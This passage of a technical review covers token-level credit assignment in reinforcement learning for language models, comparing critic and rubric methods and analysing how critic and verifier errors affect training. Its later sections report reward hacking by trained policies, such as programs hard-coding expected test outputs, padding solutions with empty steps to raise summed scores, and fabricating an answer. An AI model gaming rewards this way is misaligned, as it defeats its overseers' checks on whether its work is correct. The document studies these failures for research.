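Each criterion first gets a credit, which is the answer's result on that criterion (1 if met, 0 if not) minus the group average, divided by the number of criteria. Suppose three quarters of the descriptions in the group meet each of the three criteria. The two criteria this answer fails then get (0 − 0.75)/3 = −0.25 each, and the weight criterion, which it meets, gets (1 − 0.75)/3 = +0.08. The credits add up to −0.42, which is the answer's score minus the group's average score.

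The program then runs the policy over the finished answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with a criterion added to it. At each position, it measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap. A token's weight is proportional to e^(βd), where d is the divergence and β is 5 for medicine and 3 for science. The program scales the weights to average 1 and multiplies them by the criterion's credit. To save time, it does this only for the two criteria with the largest credits and spreads the other credits evenly over the tokens.

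Suppose the policy gives "cheap" a probability of 50% with the original prompt and 0% with the criterion added, and its other predictions stay the same. With β at 5, "cheap" gets a weight of about 2.9 and every other word gets 0.98, so about 97% of this criterion's penalty still falls on the other words. If the probability with the original prompt were 90%, the weight on "cheap" would be about 12.

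The next table compares the methods on the bike description, with advantages scaled so that each column averages −1. We assume that adding the word limit changes all predictions equally.

| Tokens | One score | *Rubrics to Tokens* | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap" | −1 | −2.69 | −2.13 |
| "weighs only 11 kilograms" | −1 | −0.17 | −0.99 |
| The other 95 words | −1 | −1.02 | −0.99 |

Both methods penalize "cheap" more than the rest and spread the penalty for length over the whole answer. *Rubrics to Tokens* also protects the words about the weight. CoCA does not, because it gives the weight criterion the smallest credit. If every answer in the group used "cheap", CoCA's credit for the criterion that word fails would be 0, and the word would get no penalty.

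A word limit might change the policy's predictions mostly at the ends of sentences, where the response could have ended. CoCA would then place more of the penalty there. Zhai and colleagues use a similar comparison, but they list response length among the rewards their method cannot localize and recommend spreading such rewards evenly.

### How well CoCA worked

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions with an average of about 7.5 criteria each. The average score on seven benchmarks was 55.3 before training, 60.3 after training with one rubric score per answer, and 64.5 after training with CoCA. The best of the other methods they tested scored 61.4. In medicine, CoCA fixed 46.3% of the criteria that the original model had failed, compared with 36.7% for ordinary rubric training. It also broke 8.6% of the criteria that the original model had met, compared with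 10.8% for ordinary rubric training.

gpt-oss-120b judged the answers in both training and the tests. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rescored the answers, CoCA's lead over ordinary rubric training fell from 4.2 points to 3.4. CoCA also led by 3.8 points on MedQA and 2.8 on GPQA Diamond, which both use questions with known answers. Its medical answers became much longer during training, which may have helped them cover more criteria, but its scientific answers ended up shorter than those from ordinary training.

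Shuffling CoCA's weights among the tokens of each answer reduced its average score to 53.1, below the score before training. The size of this drop is surprising because CoCA shifts credit only gently. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments on database queries, shuffling removed the gain but did little further damage. Giving all the selected criteria the same token weights reduced CoCA's average to 61.7, so locating each criterion separately also helps.

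To check the locations directly, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra mark the relevant words in 1,000 criterion-answer pairs. In 98.8% of pairs, adding the criterion changed the policy's predictions more at the marked words than elsewhere. The change was at least twice as large there in 47% of the medical pairs and 62% of the scientific ones. CoCA therefore usually favors the right part of the answer but doesn't isolate it. The extra passes through the policy lengthened each training step by only 3.8%.

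### When the fault is something missing

Suppose the rubric also requires a mention of the bike's two-year warranty, which the description omits. There are no words to penalize for this error, just as when a translation leaves out a clause.

When a description omits a required element, such as the warranty, *Rubrics to Tokens* treats every token as irrelevant to that criterion, so the omission lowers only the score for the whole answer. The policy can still learn to mention the warranty if another description in the group does, because the words that mention it get a positive advantage. If none does, the policy can't learn to add it from either the token scores or the answer scores.

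The relevance model sometimes does better than its labeling rules. In one example from the paper, a criterion requires the answer to state that human emissions are the main cause of recent global warming, but the answer gives the sun as the cause. Under the rules, no token is relevant because the required statement is missing, but the relevance model marks the false statement about the sun.

CoCA can also penalize specific tokens for an omission that leaves no false statement. Adding the warranty criterion to the prompt makes the policy more likely to start a sentence about the warranty, so its predictions change wherever such a sentence could begin. The tokens it wrote at those points, including the one that ended the answer, get a larger share of the penalty.

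Zhai and colleagues observed this effect in instruction following. The prompt already contained the criteria, so they removed one at a time instead of adding one. When an answer lacked required quotation marks, the change in predictions moved to the answer's first token, where the opening mark should have been. *Rubrics to Tokens* gives a similar example, in which an answer began with "Answer:" instead of "My Answer:" and the relevance scores were near zero throughout.

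Penalizing the token that ended the description makes the policy less likely to stop there, but the policy may continue with something other than the missing warranty information. The comparison also ignores whether the criterion makes a token more or less likely, so a token that becomes more likely still gets a larger penalty when the answer fails the criterion. Zhu and colleagues tried using the change in the written token's own probability, which does capture this difference, but the average score fell to 54.2.

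A judge can also link an omission to a specific step. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a judge names the step of a mathematical solution that each criterion concerns, or reports that no step is relevant. A missing piece of reasoning earns 0 instead of a penalty. But training compares each step with the same-numbered step in other solutions, so a 0 at step 3 becomes a negative advantage if the other solutions earned credit there. If the judge finds no relevant step, the omission gets no step penalty. The comparison also relies on step 3 serving a similar purpose in each solution, which it may not when the solutions take different approaches.

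## What the cases show about credit assignment and sample efficiency

In all seven cases, researchers expected the policy to learn more per answer from localized penalties than from a single score. Marks can speed up learning by identifying which tokens earned the existing reward, without changing what the policy learns. They can also change what it learns by adding a judgment that the existing reward lacks. A result from 1999 helps distinguish these effects.

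### Rewards that leave the goal unchanged

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards a designer can give along the way without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Extra rewards of this form, known as potential-based shaping, leave the best policy unchanged in every task. For an extra reward of any other form, some task exists in which it makes a different policy best.

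In text generation, the state is the text so far, and the discount factor γ is usually 1. The extra rewards over an answer then add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If all finished answers have a potential of 0, each answer to a prompt gets the same total, −Φ(prompt). A critic's rewards therefore leave the goal unchanged if they add up to the same total for every answer to a prompt.

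Critic penalties generally don't preserve the ranking set by outcome rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns an outcome reward of 1, but the critic marks three clumsy words at −0.5 each, while a wrong answer earns 0 and has no marks. The penalties lower the correct answer's total to −0.5, below the wrong answer's 0. With a step penalty of 5, CAPO's policy faced such a trade-off and learned to write long, safe solutions that were less accurate.

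An answer that earns the full outcome reward and contains nothing for the critic to mark still scores highest after penalties are added. The trade-off arises when the policy can't reliably write such an answer. Rewards for approved text are riskier, because even a flawless answer can then score higher by being longer.

Two methods from earlier sections do preserve the goal. SCAR only divides up the reward model's score, and Wu and colleagues' sentence rewards for toxicity add up to the score of the whole text, apart from a constant. Any critic's penalties could preserve the goal too if their total were added back at the end of the answer, but this would remove most of their effect. From any token onward, the remaining penalties and the amount added back would sum to the amount already deducted, whatever the policy writes next. If later text doesn't affect the earlier marks, this sum works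 like a baseline. It can make updates less noisy or help a value function learn, but on average it doesn't change the direction of the policy's updates. Penalties for errors that the outcome reward misses therefore have to change the goal to train the policy to avoid those errors.

BALTO's weights apply to the update, so they make a wrong figure such as "11.4%" less likely every time the critic marks it. They add up to zero within an answer, which looks like the same condition, but they would cancel out only if they were used as rewards.

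### Text2Grad's discounting argument

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why Text2Grad should assign credit better than a single score. They compare placing a reward on a token with adding the same reward to a score at the end. In their formula, a reward's influence on earlier tokens shrinks by a factor of γλ, which they take to be 0.95, for each token in between. If the faulty token is 20 tokens from the end, a final score affects it with a weight of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, while a mark on the token itself has a weight of 1. From this ratio of about 2.8, they conclude that token-level feedback is nearly three times as effective for early credit assignment.

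The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The ratio depends entirely on the distance chosen between the fault and the end of the text. It is 1.3 at 5 tokens and about 169 at 100. The ratio is also the same for the faulty token and every token before it, so the mark increases the penalty on all of them without concentrating it more on the faulty one. For example, a token 10 places before the fault gets a weight of 0.60 from the mark and 0.21 from the final score, again a ratio of 2.8.

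Without discounting, γλ is 1, so the ratio is 1 at every distance. GRPO has no γλ factor. PPO for language models usually sets γ to 1 and λ below 1, but it also has a value function, which the simplified formula leaves out. An accurate value function lowers its estimate as soon as the policy writes the fault, so the fault gets the same advantage whether the penalty comes at the fault or at the end. The figure of 2.8 applies to PPO before its value function has learned anything. Marks may well help at that stage, because they give the value function nearer rewards to learn from.

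Token rewards also have a benefit that the formula doesn't show and that doesn't depend on discounting. The formula counts only the marks from a given token onward, even for the final score. A real final score includes every mark, so it also penalizes text written after the last error. In the sentence about the bridge, the last three words got −2 from a single score and 0 from token rewards.

### BALTO's variance theorem

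Each update uses a limited sample of answers to estimate how to improve the policy on average. The variance of this estimate measures how much it would change with another sample. *BALTO* proves that its updates have lower variance than GRPO's under certain conditions.

The proof considers an answer of T tokens, N of them wrong. It assumes that the tokens' gradients all have the same distribution, with variance σ², and that the average correlation between pairs of gradients is zero or positive.

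GRPO gives all T tokens the same advantage, whose square averages 1. Under the assumptions, its variance is at least Tσ². BALTO gives the wrong tokens a total weight of −N and the supported tokens a total of +N, so the sizes of the weights add up to 2N. Even if the correlations are as unfavorable as possible, the variance is at most (2N)²σ². Averaging over answers gives a sufficient condition for BALTO to have the lower variance:

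4 · E[N²] < T

A 400-token answer meets the condition if it has fewer than 10 wrong tokens. At the average error rate in the researchers' financial questions, 2.77%, it has about 11 and narrowly fails, since 4 × 11² = 484, which is more than 400. At a constant error rate, the number of wrong tokens (N) grows in proportion to the answer's length (T), so N² grows faster than T and longer answers fail. The limit is about 326 tokens at the 2.77% rate and about 715 at the median rate of 1.87%. The condition uses the average of N² across answers, so it is harder to meet when errors are spread unevenly among them. If half the answers had no errors and the rest had twice the average rate, the limit would fall from 326 to 163 tokens.

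BALTO can still have lower variance than GRPO when an answer fails the condition, because the condition compares BALTO's largest possible variance with GRPO's smallest. Suppose the 400-token answer has 11 wrong and 200 supported tokens, and the gradients are uncorrelated. BALTO's variance is then (11 + 11²/200)σ², or about 11.6σ², which is about 34 times lower than GRPO's 400σ², even though the guarantee doesn't apply.

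The theorem has other limits, most of which the researchers state. It covers only the variation among answers with the same reward and the same labels, so it doesn't rank the methods by total variance. It also leaves out clipping and the division by answer length. Low variance is useful only if the update still carries information, since a policy that never changes has no variance. During training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients had an average size of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the answer-level methods. That measurement combines useful signal and noise, so it can't show that the updates were better.

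A second theorem is that, with a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO's expected update shrinks toward zero as error-free answers become rare. This matters in practice because if 1 answer in 100 is error-free, only about 8% of groups of eight contain one, and the other groups give GRPO no learning signal. In the theorem, the penalty on a rare failure also grows without limit as the share of error-free answers approaches 100%, but with groups of eight it can't go beyond about −2.6.

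The first part of this theorem points to the clearest source of sample efficiency in the seven cases, which is learning from groups in which every answer gets the same outcome score. CAPO, BoT-GRPO, BALTO and the token scores in *Rubrics to Tokens* all make this possible. EGCA and the method of Jin and colleagues don't, because they only redistribute or multiply GRPO's advantage, which is zero for such groups.

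### Should training penalize the text after an error?

In *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train language models that solve problems with tools such as a code interpreter. Their method, Error-Localized Policy Optimization (ELPO), penalizes the decisive error and everything after it more strongly than usual. In *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train robots with Martingale GRPO, which instead removes the penalty from everything after the last error.

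ELPO finds the decisive error by binary search, without a critic. It keeps the first half of a failed solution and has the policy finish it one to three times. If any attempt succeeds, the decisive error must come later, so the search moves to the second half; otherwise it moves to the first. This repeats until one step is left, which Liang and colleagues call the first irrecoverable step. When they edited single steps in failed solutions and let the policy continue, correcting the first irrecoverable step led to many more correct solutions than correcting a random error.

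"Irrecoverable" here means only that a few attempts failed. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time from some point will still fail three attempts in a row 34% of the time. On failed problems from AIME 2024, the search agreed with a separate test of recoverability 66.8% of the time, compared with 32.6% for a randomly chosen step.

ELPO then loosens the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.315 for that step and the rest of the solution. A penalized token that started at a probability of 0.10 then keeps contributing to the update until its probability falls to about 0.069, instead of 0.08.

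Removing the looser limit lowered ELPO's score from 48.1% to 47.2% on AIME 2024 and from 31.1% to 29.8% on AIME 2025. The paper's text reports an improvement on AIME 2024, but its table shows this drop. Replacing ELPO's comparison of branches with ordinary credit assignment lowered the scores more, to 43.4% and 28.9%. Most of ELPO's gain therefore came from comparing these different continuations, and little came from the stronger penalties.

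In Martingale GRPO, a model reviews video of each failed attempt to find the last visible error from which the robot did not recover. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,024 failed attempts and used some of them to train this model. If the robot drops a hammer, tries to pick it up and runs out of time, the method still penalizes the drop but removes the penalty from the efforts to pick it up. It leaves the rewards for successful attempts unchanged.

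The method's name comes from a mathematical argument about when such penalties are useless. Once failure is certain, the robot receives the same penalty whatever it does. An equal penalty on all the available actions adds noise but doesn't change the policy update on average, because the actions' probabilities must still add up to one. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing these penalties leaves the expected update unchanged and cannot increase the update's variance, as long as the stopping point depends only on what has happened so far. More generally, the result holds whenever small changes to the policy could no longer affect the chance of success.

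If recovery is still possible, removing the penalties weakens the learning signal. Suppose the robot tries to pick up the dropped hammer from the side half the time and from above half the time, and that the side grip succeeds 30% of the time and the top grip 10%. With +1 for success and −1 for failure, the average weights are −0.4 for the side grip and −0.8 for the top grip, a difference of 0.4. Without the failure penalties, they are 0.3 and 0.1, a difference of 0.2. The robot still learns to prefer the side grip, but from a signal half as strong.

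The guarantee also doesn't cover the method as Zhao and colleagues use it, because the video model chooses the stopping point after seeing how the attempt ends. They acknowledge this and rely on experiments, in which average success on seven tasks rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. On two of the tasks, they also tried reducing all failure penalties equally, to the same total weight.

| Penalties for failed attempts | Hammer (%) | Handover (%) |
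|---|---|---|
| On the whole attempt | 74.2 | 34.8 |
| Reduced equally throughout | 77.7 | 40.6 |
| Up to a random point | 71.9 | 41.4 |
| Up to the last unrecovered error | 81.3 | 43.8 |

Half of the gain on the hammer task, and about two thirds on the handover task, came from penalizing failures less. The remaining leads over reducing the penalty equally everywhere are 9 and 8 of 256 test runs, so the evidence that it matters where the penalty is reduced is still weak.

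The two methods differ most when ELPO's search correctly identifies an irrecoverable step. The robot argument implies that penalizing the text after such a step achieves nothing on average, yet ELPO strengthens those penalties. One defense is that the search is often wrong, and if it stops too early, the true error is in the later text. Another is that the later text can contain bad habits that would spoil other solutions too. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a policy trained with a rival method ran a program that printed nothing, ran the same program again, and then made up an answer of 123.

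Removing the penalty is therefore justified when the outcome is settled, or when the later text correctly follows from the error or tries to repair it. A stronger penalty is justified when the later text repeats the error or adds new ones, or when it is unclear where the error is. Neither method checks which of these applies. A critic that reads the text can check this, at least in principle. For example, CAPO's prompt exempts steps that correctly use an earlier wrong result, but still allows the critic to mark new mistakes.

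### How much faster the policies learned

The table lists the evidence on learning speed from one method in each case.

| Case | Evidence on speed | Critic's computing time | Same critic in the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and summaries: Cao and colleagues | higher reward for equal samples and for equal compute | counted | no |
| Translation: Ramos and colleagues | steadier rise in reward; no figure for speed | similar for both versions | yes |
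| Written critiques: Wang and colleagues | best reward after 75% of training steps, against 97% | counted; steps took 11% longer | no |
| Mathematics: BoT-GRPO | higher scores in half as many steps | not counted | no |
| Facts: *BALTO* | faithfulness rose faster per step | not counted, but baselines used the critic too | yes |
| Code: EGCA | higher pass rate; no figure for speed | reported separately; training took 18% longer | no |
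| Rubrics: *Rubrics to Tokens* | more answers met every criterion; no figure for speed | reported separately; 8.5% more | same judge, but no relevance model |

Only Cao and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the critic at equal compute. Counting training steps measures sample efficiency, because each step uses a fixed number of answers, but it leaves out the computing the critic needs to read those answers. Halving the number of steps saves time only if the critic makes each step less than twice as long. Time is also an imperfect measure when the critic is a commercial model such as Claude, because much of the computing happens on another company's machines and is charged as a fee.

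The rows with the same critic in the baseline are the best evidence that location matters, because both policies learn from the same judgments. They mostly show that the policy trained with located errors ends up better. This is also a form of sample efficiency if both policies trained on the same number of answers, but it doesn't measure how many fewer answers a policy needs when errors are marked. *BALTO* plots faithfulness against training steps and finds faster early gains than with answer-level rewards, but the plotted curves are logarithmic fits to the data. A rising logarithmic curve never levels off or dips, so it can't show whether a policy had stopped improving.

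Text2Grad's earlier plateau is weaker evidence because its policy and the PPO policy were trained on different rewards. A measure separate from the training rewards avoids that problem, but a change of goal can also make it rise faster. In Cao and colleagues' ROUGE experiment, such a change explains the preference score's faster rise more than faster credit assignment does.

On this evidence, marking the right tokens usually produces a better policy from the same number of answers. The largest speedup in the table is twofold, not counting the critic's compute. The figures come from different models, tasks and budgets, so Zhang does not rank methods across papers and instead records whether each paper's method and baselines had the same budget.

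ELPO keeps the budget equal by giving each problem 16 attempts and counting every continuation that its search samples as one of them. With a seven-billion-parameter model, ELPO averaged 60.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for the next-best method and 51.2% for GRPO.

### Dense credit without marked spans

Critics that mark spans are a small part of the research on credit assignment. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 56 propose methods for assigning credit. In 32 of the 42 papers it examines most closely, the method addresses the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

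Many of these methods estimate the chance of success at several points in an answer and credit each part with the change in that estimate. SPA-RL, for example, trains a small network to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The last estimate should equal the outcome reward, so the credits add up to that reward minus the starting estimate. When the last estimate meets this condition, the method is a form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the training goal unchanged.

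A language model can also estimate the chance of success, which makes it a generative value model. IGPO, a method for models that work over several turns, allows this. It credits each turn with the increase in the logarithm of the estimated chance, so a turn that raises the chance from 20% to 40% gets as much credit as one that raises it from 40% to 80%. Like the process reward models used in mathematics, a generative value model predicts success instead of judging whether the text is right, so it depends on reliable estimates.

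*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gets token rewards from a judge without asking it to quote anything. The judge, a frozen copy of the original policy, decides whether an answer meets a criterion. A backward pass through the judge then estimates how much each token contributed to the verdict, and the method divides the reward among the tokens in proportion to a scaled version of those contributions. The shares add up to the original reward. On two sets of medical questions, the method matched GRPO's best score in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps, a gain similar to those in the table.

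The method assigns credit only to text that meets a criterion. If the judge's verdict is negative, every token gets 0 for that criterion. The method can penalize specific tokens only through criteria that describe a fault and carry a negative weight.

Results also depend on how each token's contribution is measured. With the smallest policy, training with the paper's measure gave a score of 44.5 on the HealthBench medical questions, compared with 39.5 for GRPO in the main experiment. Two simpler measures, which ignore whether a token counted for or against the verdict, gave 38.7 and 38.0, slightly worse than GRPO. The paper presents both as improvements on GRPO, but the GRPO scores it uses for that comparison are identical to the untrained model's scores elsewhere in the paper. Dense rewards alone did not guarantee an improvement here, just as random marks did not in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

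Dense credit can also come from a copy of the policy that sees a reference solution. In self-distillation, this copy acts as the teacher, and the policy learns to match its predictions without seeing the solution. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. The policy had also begun to mention a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. Some of the teacher's predictions depend on information the policy can't have, so the policy can match them only by learning to guess it.

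Their own method keeps the teacher's predictions but gives them a smaller role. The correctness of the final answer determines whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher's predictions determine only by how much, based on how much access to the solution changes the token's probability. This takes one extra pass through the model. After 200 steps on problems that combine images and text, the policy was more accurate than one trained with GRPO for 400 steps.

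Yang and colleagues argue that the direction of an update must be reliable, even if the signal behind it is sparse, whereas its size benefits from detail at every token and can tolerate more error. Their teacher affects only the size, so its mistakes can only make a correct update too large or too small. In Li and Ng's method for factual answers, the outcome instead sets the size of each sentence's update and the critic sets its direction. Most span critics also set the direction in at least some answers, so a mistaken mark can make correct text less likely.

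## What happens when the critic is wrong

A false mark penalizes correct text, and a missed error goes unpenalized. A misplaced mark does both, because the critic detects an error but marks the words beside it. In "The old bridge opened in March 1931 after long delays", the wrong words are "March 1931". The table shows the weights on those two words for different marks, with −1 on each marked word as before.

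| Critic's marks | Direct advantages | Rewards summed onward |
|---|---|---|
| "March 1931" (correct) | −1, −1 | −2, −1 |
| nothing (missed error) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "opened in" (too early) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "after long" (too late) | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| "March 1931" and "old bridge" (one false mark) | −1, −1 | −2, −1 |

Under summing, a mark that comes too late still penalizes the date, because later penalties count against earlier words, but a mark that comes too early penalizes only words before the error. With direct advantages, a misplaced mark misses the date whether it is early or late. The false mark makes "old bridge" less likely and leaves the weights on the date unchanged.

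An error the critic misses does the most harm when an outcome reward or normalization gives unmarked text a positive weight, because the update then makes the error more likely.

### Why most marks can be false

Suppose a 300-token answer contains 9 wrong tokens. A critic that marks 90% of the wrong tokens and 5% of the correct ones will make about 8 correct marks (9 × 0.9) and 15 false ones (291 × 0.05). It classifies 95% of the tokens correctly, but nearly two thirds of its marks are on correct text.

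The balance worsens as the policy improves, because there are fewer errors to find and just as much correct text to mark by mistake.

| Wrong tokens in 300 | Correct marks | False marks | Share of marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 14 | 67% |
| 9 | 8 | 15 | 36% |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 15% |

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) had two models judge the same solutions to competition mathematics problems. GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of the steps as wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked 10.1%. If Claude was right every time, GPT-5-mini caught 86.4% of the wrong steps and accepted 88.3% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, it would mark about 87 wrong steps as wrong, along with about 105 correct ones. Claude surely made mistakes too, but the two models' error rates can't both be right.

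Training can still move in the right direction when most of the critic's marks are false. Suppose the policy could write either the correct date, "May 1932", or a wrong one. If the first critic's mistakes are random, the correct date gets an average weight of −0.05 and the wrong date −0.90. The policy still moves toward the correct date, with 85% of the signal that a perfect critic would give. The difference between the rates at which the critic marks wrong and correct text, here 0.85, is called Youden's index. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites a similar result for whole answers, in which random errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as the index is positive.

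The critic is also much more precise than a single score. It puts 36% of the penalty's weight on the wrong tokens, compared with only 3% if the penalty applied to the whole answer.

The argument fails if the policy has a third option that the critic never marks. If the policy writes "in the 1930s" or gives no date, it gets a weight of 0, which is better than the −0.05 for the correct date. Random false marks on checkable statements can therefore train the policy to make fewer such statements, even when it could state the facts correctly. Penalties already favor shorter answers when nothing balances them, and this effect adds to that tendency.

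### *BALTO*'s noise experiment

*BALTO* deliberately added errors to its critic's labels while training Qwen3-8B on the financial questions. In one run, it removed the labels from a random 20% of the wrong tokens. In another, it labeled a random 20% of the supported tokens as wrong.

| Labels | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
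| 20% of supported tokens marked wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

The paper concludes that marking correct text as wrong does more damage than missing errors. That holds when the percentages are equal, but false marks then alter far more labels. In an answer with 9 wrong tokens and 200 supported ones, a 20% rate of each mistake removes about 2 error labels and adds 40 false marks. Per altered label in this example, missed errors lower the score by about five times as many points as false marks.

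The 40 false marks also affect the positive weights. Without them, each supported token in this answer gets 9/200, or +0.045. With them, 49 tokens get −1 and the other 160 supported tokens get 49/160, or about +0.31. The weights still add up to zero and the truly wrong tokens still account for −9, so the 200 supported tokens still share +9, an average of +0.045 each. Random false marks therefore leave the average update unchanged before clipping.

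False marks make individual updates much noisier. If the tokens' gradients are uncorrelated, the variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which rises from about 9 to 64. The effect is worse for answers with no errors, which make up most answers late in training. Their weights would otherwise all be 0, so the update that false marks produce is pure noise. The 20-point loss probably comes from this noise and from the way clipping distorts it.

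A false-mark rate of 20% is also far higher than that of *BALTO*'s own critic. At the precision that critic showed in the human check, the example would have roughly 2 false marks instead of 40.

Consistent mistakes can do more harm than more frequent random ones because they don't cancel out. Suppose a critic marks "about 11%" as wrong whenever the document says 11.4%. Every such mark pushes the policy in the same direction, so it learns to stop rounding. Voting over several critiques, as CAPO does, can't remove these marks.

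### Reward errors that help or stall training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, developed a theory of when a wrong reward matters. They assume one prompt, a fixed list of possible answers and exact gradients. In the simplest case, where answers have no features in common, the policy's raw score for answer y changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. A likely answer with a slightly above-average reward can therefore gain faster than an excellent answer that the policy rarely writes.

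Suppose the policy can give a wrong date, a vague one or the exact one. The table shows how fast each answer's raw score changes when the rewards are correct and when the vague answer wrongly gets a reward of 0.

| Answer | Probability | Correct reward | Rate of change | Wrong reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 0.69 | 0 | −0.110 | 0 | −0.007 |
| Vague date | 0.30 | 0.5 | +0.102 | 0 | −0.003 |
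| Exact date | 0.01 | 1 | +0.008 | 1 | +0.010 |

With correct rewards, the vague answer gains about 12 times as fast as the exact one. By the time the policy nearly always writes the vague answer, the exact answer is still so rare that its score hardly moves. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall this way for an arbitrarily long time. A critic that wrongly scores the vague answer at 0 helps training by removing this competition.

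A critic's errors do harm mainly when they overrate bad answers. If the reward is high enough, the policy learns to write the bad answer, which is reward hacking. A smaller overestimate can still draw the policy toward a mediocre answer and delay its move to better ones. A wrong reward has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer. It also usually does no harm if it is below the policy's average reward at the start of training, unless the answer was the best one.

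The theory also implies that partial credit can slow training when partly correct answers are much more common than fully correct ones, and Shang and colleagues demonstrated this. But Jin and colleagues found that partial credit raised the pass rate for web applications. Sampling may explain the difference. When fully correct answers are rare, most GRPO groups contain none, and without partial credit the policy learns nothing from those groups, a problem that doesn't arise with exact gradients.

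The theorems cover rewards for whole answers. A policy chooses each token from a similar set of probabilities, so a false mark on a span should probably also matter more when the policy uses that wording often. But the simple case leaves out that tokens in a real answer depend on each other and share parameters.

Shang and colleagues also built measures of reward-model accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak. Measures of span critics may need similar weighting, since F1 did not predict which of Text2Grad's critics would train the better policy.

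### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Missed errors do more harm once the policy learns to exploit them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a verifier that judges whole answers, accepting every correct one but also some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts, and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q).

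Suppose training raises p from 50% to 60% and q from 10% to 30%. The average reward rises by a fifth, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%. Correctness falls whenever the loss from a higher q outweighs the gain from a higher p.

Moya and colleagues identify two reasons q grows. Accepted errors supply part of the reward gradient, and their share grows as they become more common. An update that helps correct answers may also help accepted errors even more. For example, an update that favors passing the visible tests helps correct programs, but it may give more help to programs that hard-code the expected outputs.

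They also prove that the training record can't reveal the problem, even if it includes every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient. The verdicts would be the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, so a monitor would need another source of information about correctness to tell these cases apart. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

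One remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers, checking whether they are really correct, and use the results to correct the updates. In a language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and the audit-based correction reversed the trend.

This limit should apply to span critics too, because the argument doesn't depend on the length of the text being judged. If a critic marks fewer errors as training goes on, the policy may be making fewer, or it may be making errors the critic can't detect. But the theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so it doesn't cover cases where the critic marks correct text as an error.

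Checking the final answer can reveal some of the mistakes made by a critic that reads the steps. In Dong and colleagues' geometry experiment, some solutions with no detected reasoning error had wrong answers.

### Mistakes repeated across prompts

Li, Pandey and Chen tested whether the pattern of a verifier's errors matters as much as their number. They trained a very small language model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer, so its error rate stayed the same. They varied the number of problems for which the verifier accepted the same wrong answer.

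Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0%.

The difference comes from shared parameters. If "07" is accepted on one problem but rejected on the others, the penalties from the others make it less likely on the first problem too. If it is accepted on every problem, they all make it more likely. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters.

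The 16.0% figure is uncertain because the ten training runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. But more sharing led to more accepted errors in 10 of the 11 training settings, and training broke down in the other. At a higher learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs when the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem.

The pattern of errors also determines which ones are worth fixing. Corrections to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues recommend looking first for wrong answers that the model repeats across prompts.

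They also suggest that differences in the pattern of errors may explain why earlier studies disagree. In one study they cite, random verifier errors at rates up to 20% changed the validation reward by at most a point. In another, systematic errors caused delays, plateaus or collapse.

These results concern two-digit answers from a toy model. Repetition may matter more for spans, because phrases recur across prompts far more often than whole answers do. If a critic overlooks "studies show" in one answer but marks it in a hundred others, the policy will probably stop using it, whereas no penalty discourages a phrase that the critic always overlooks. False marks are harder to offset, because when a critic wrongly marks a good phrase in one answer, the other answers can restore its probability only if unmarked text gets a positive weight.

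### Adding up step scores

The policy can also exploit the way a training program combines scores. *Stop Summation* attributes the empty "thinking" steps described earlier to adding up step scores, and proposes using the lowest score instead.

Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the policy can raise it from 2.0 to 6.5 by adding five harmless steps that each score 0.9, although the bad step is still there. If the reward is the lowest score, it stays at 0.2, so padding doesn't increase it. CAPO's long, simple steps are a related problem, but an excessive penalty caused them.

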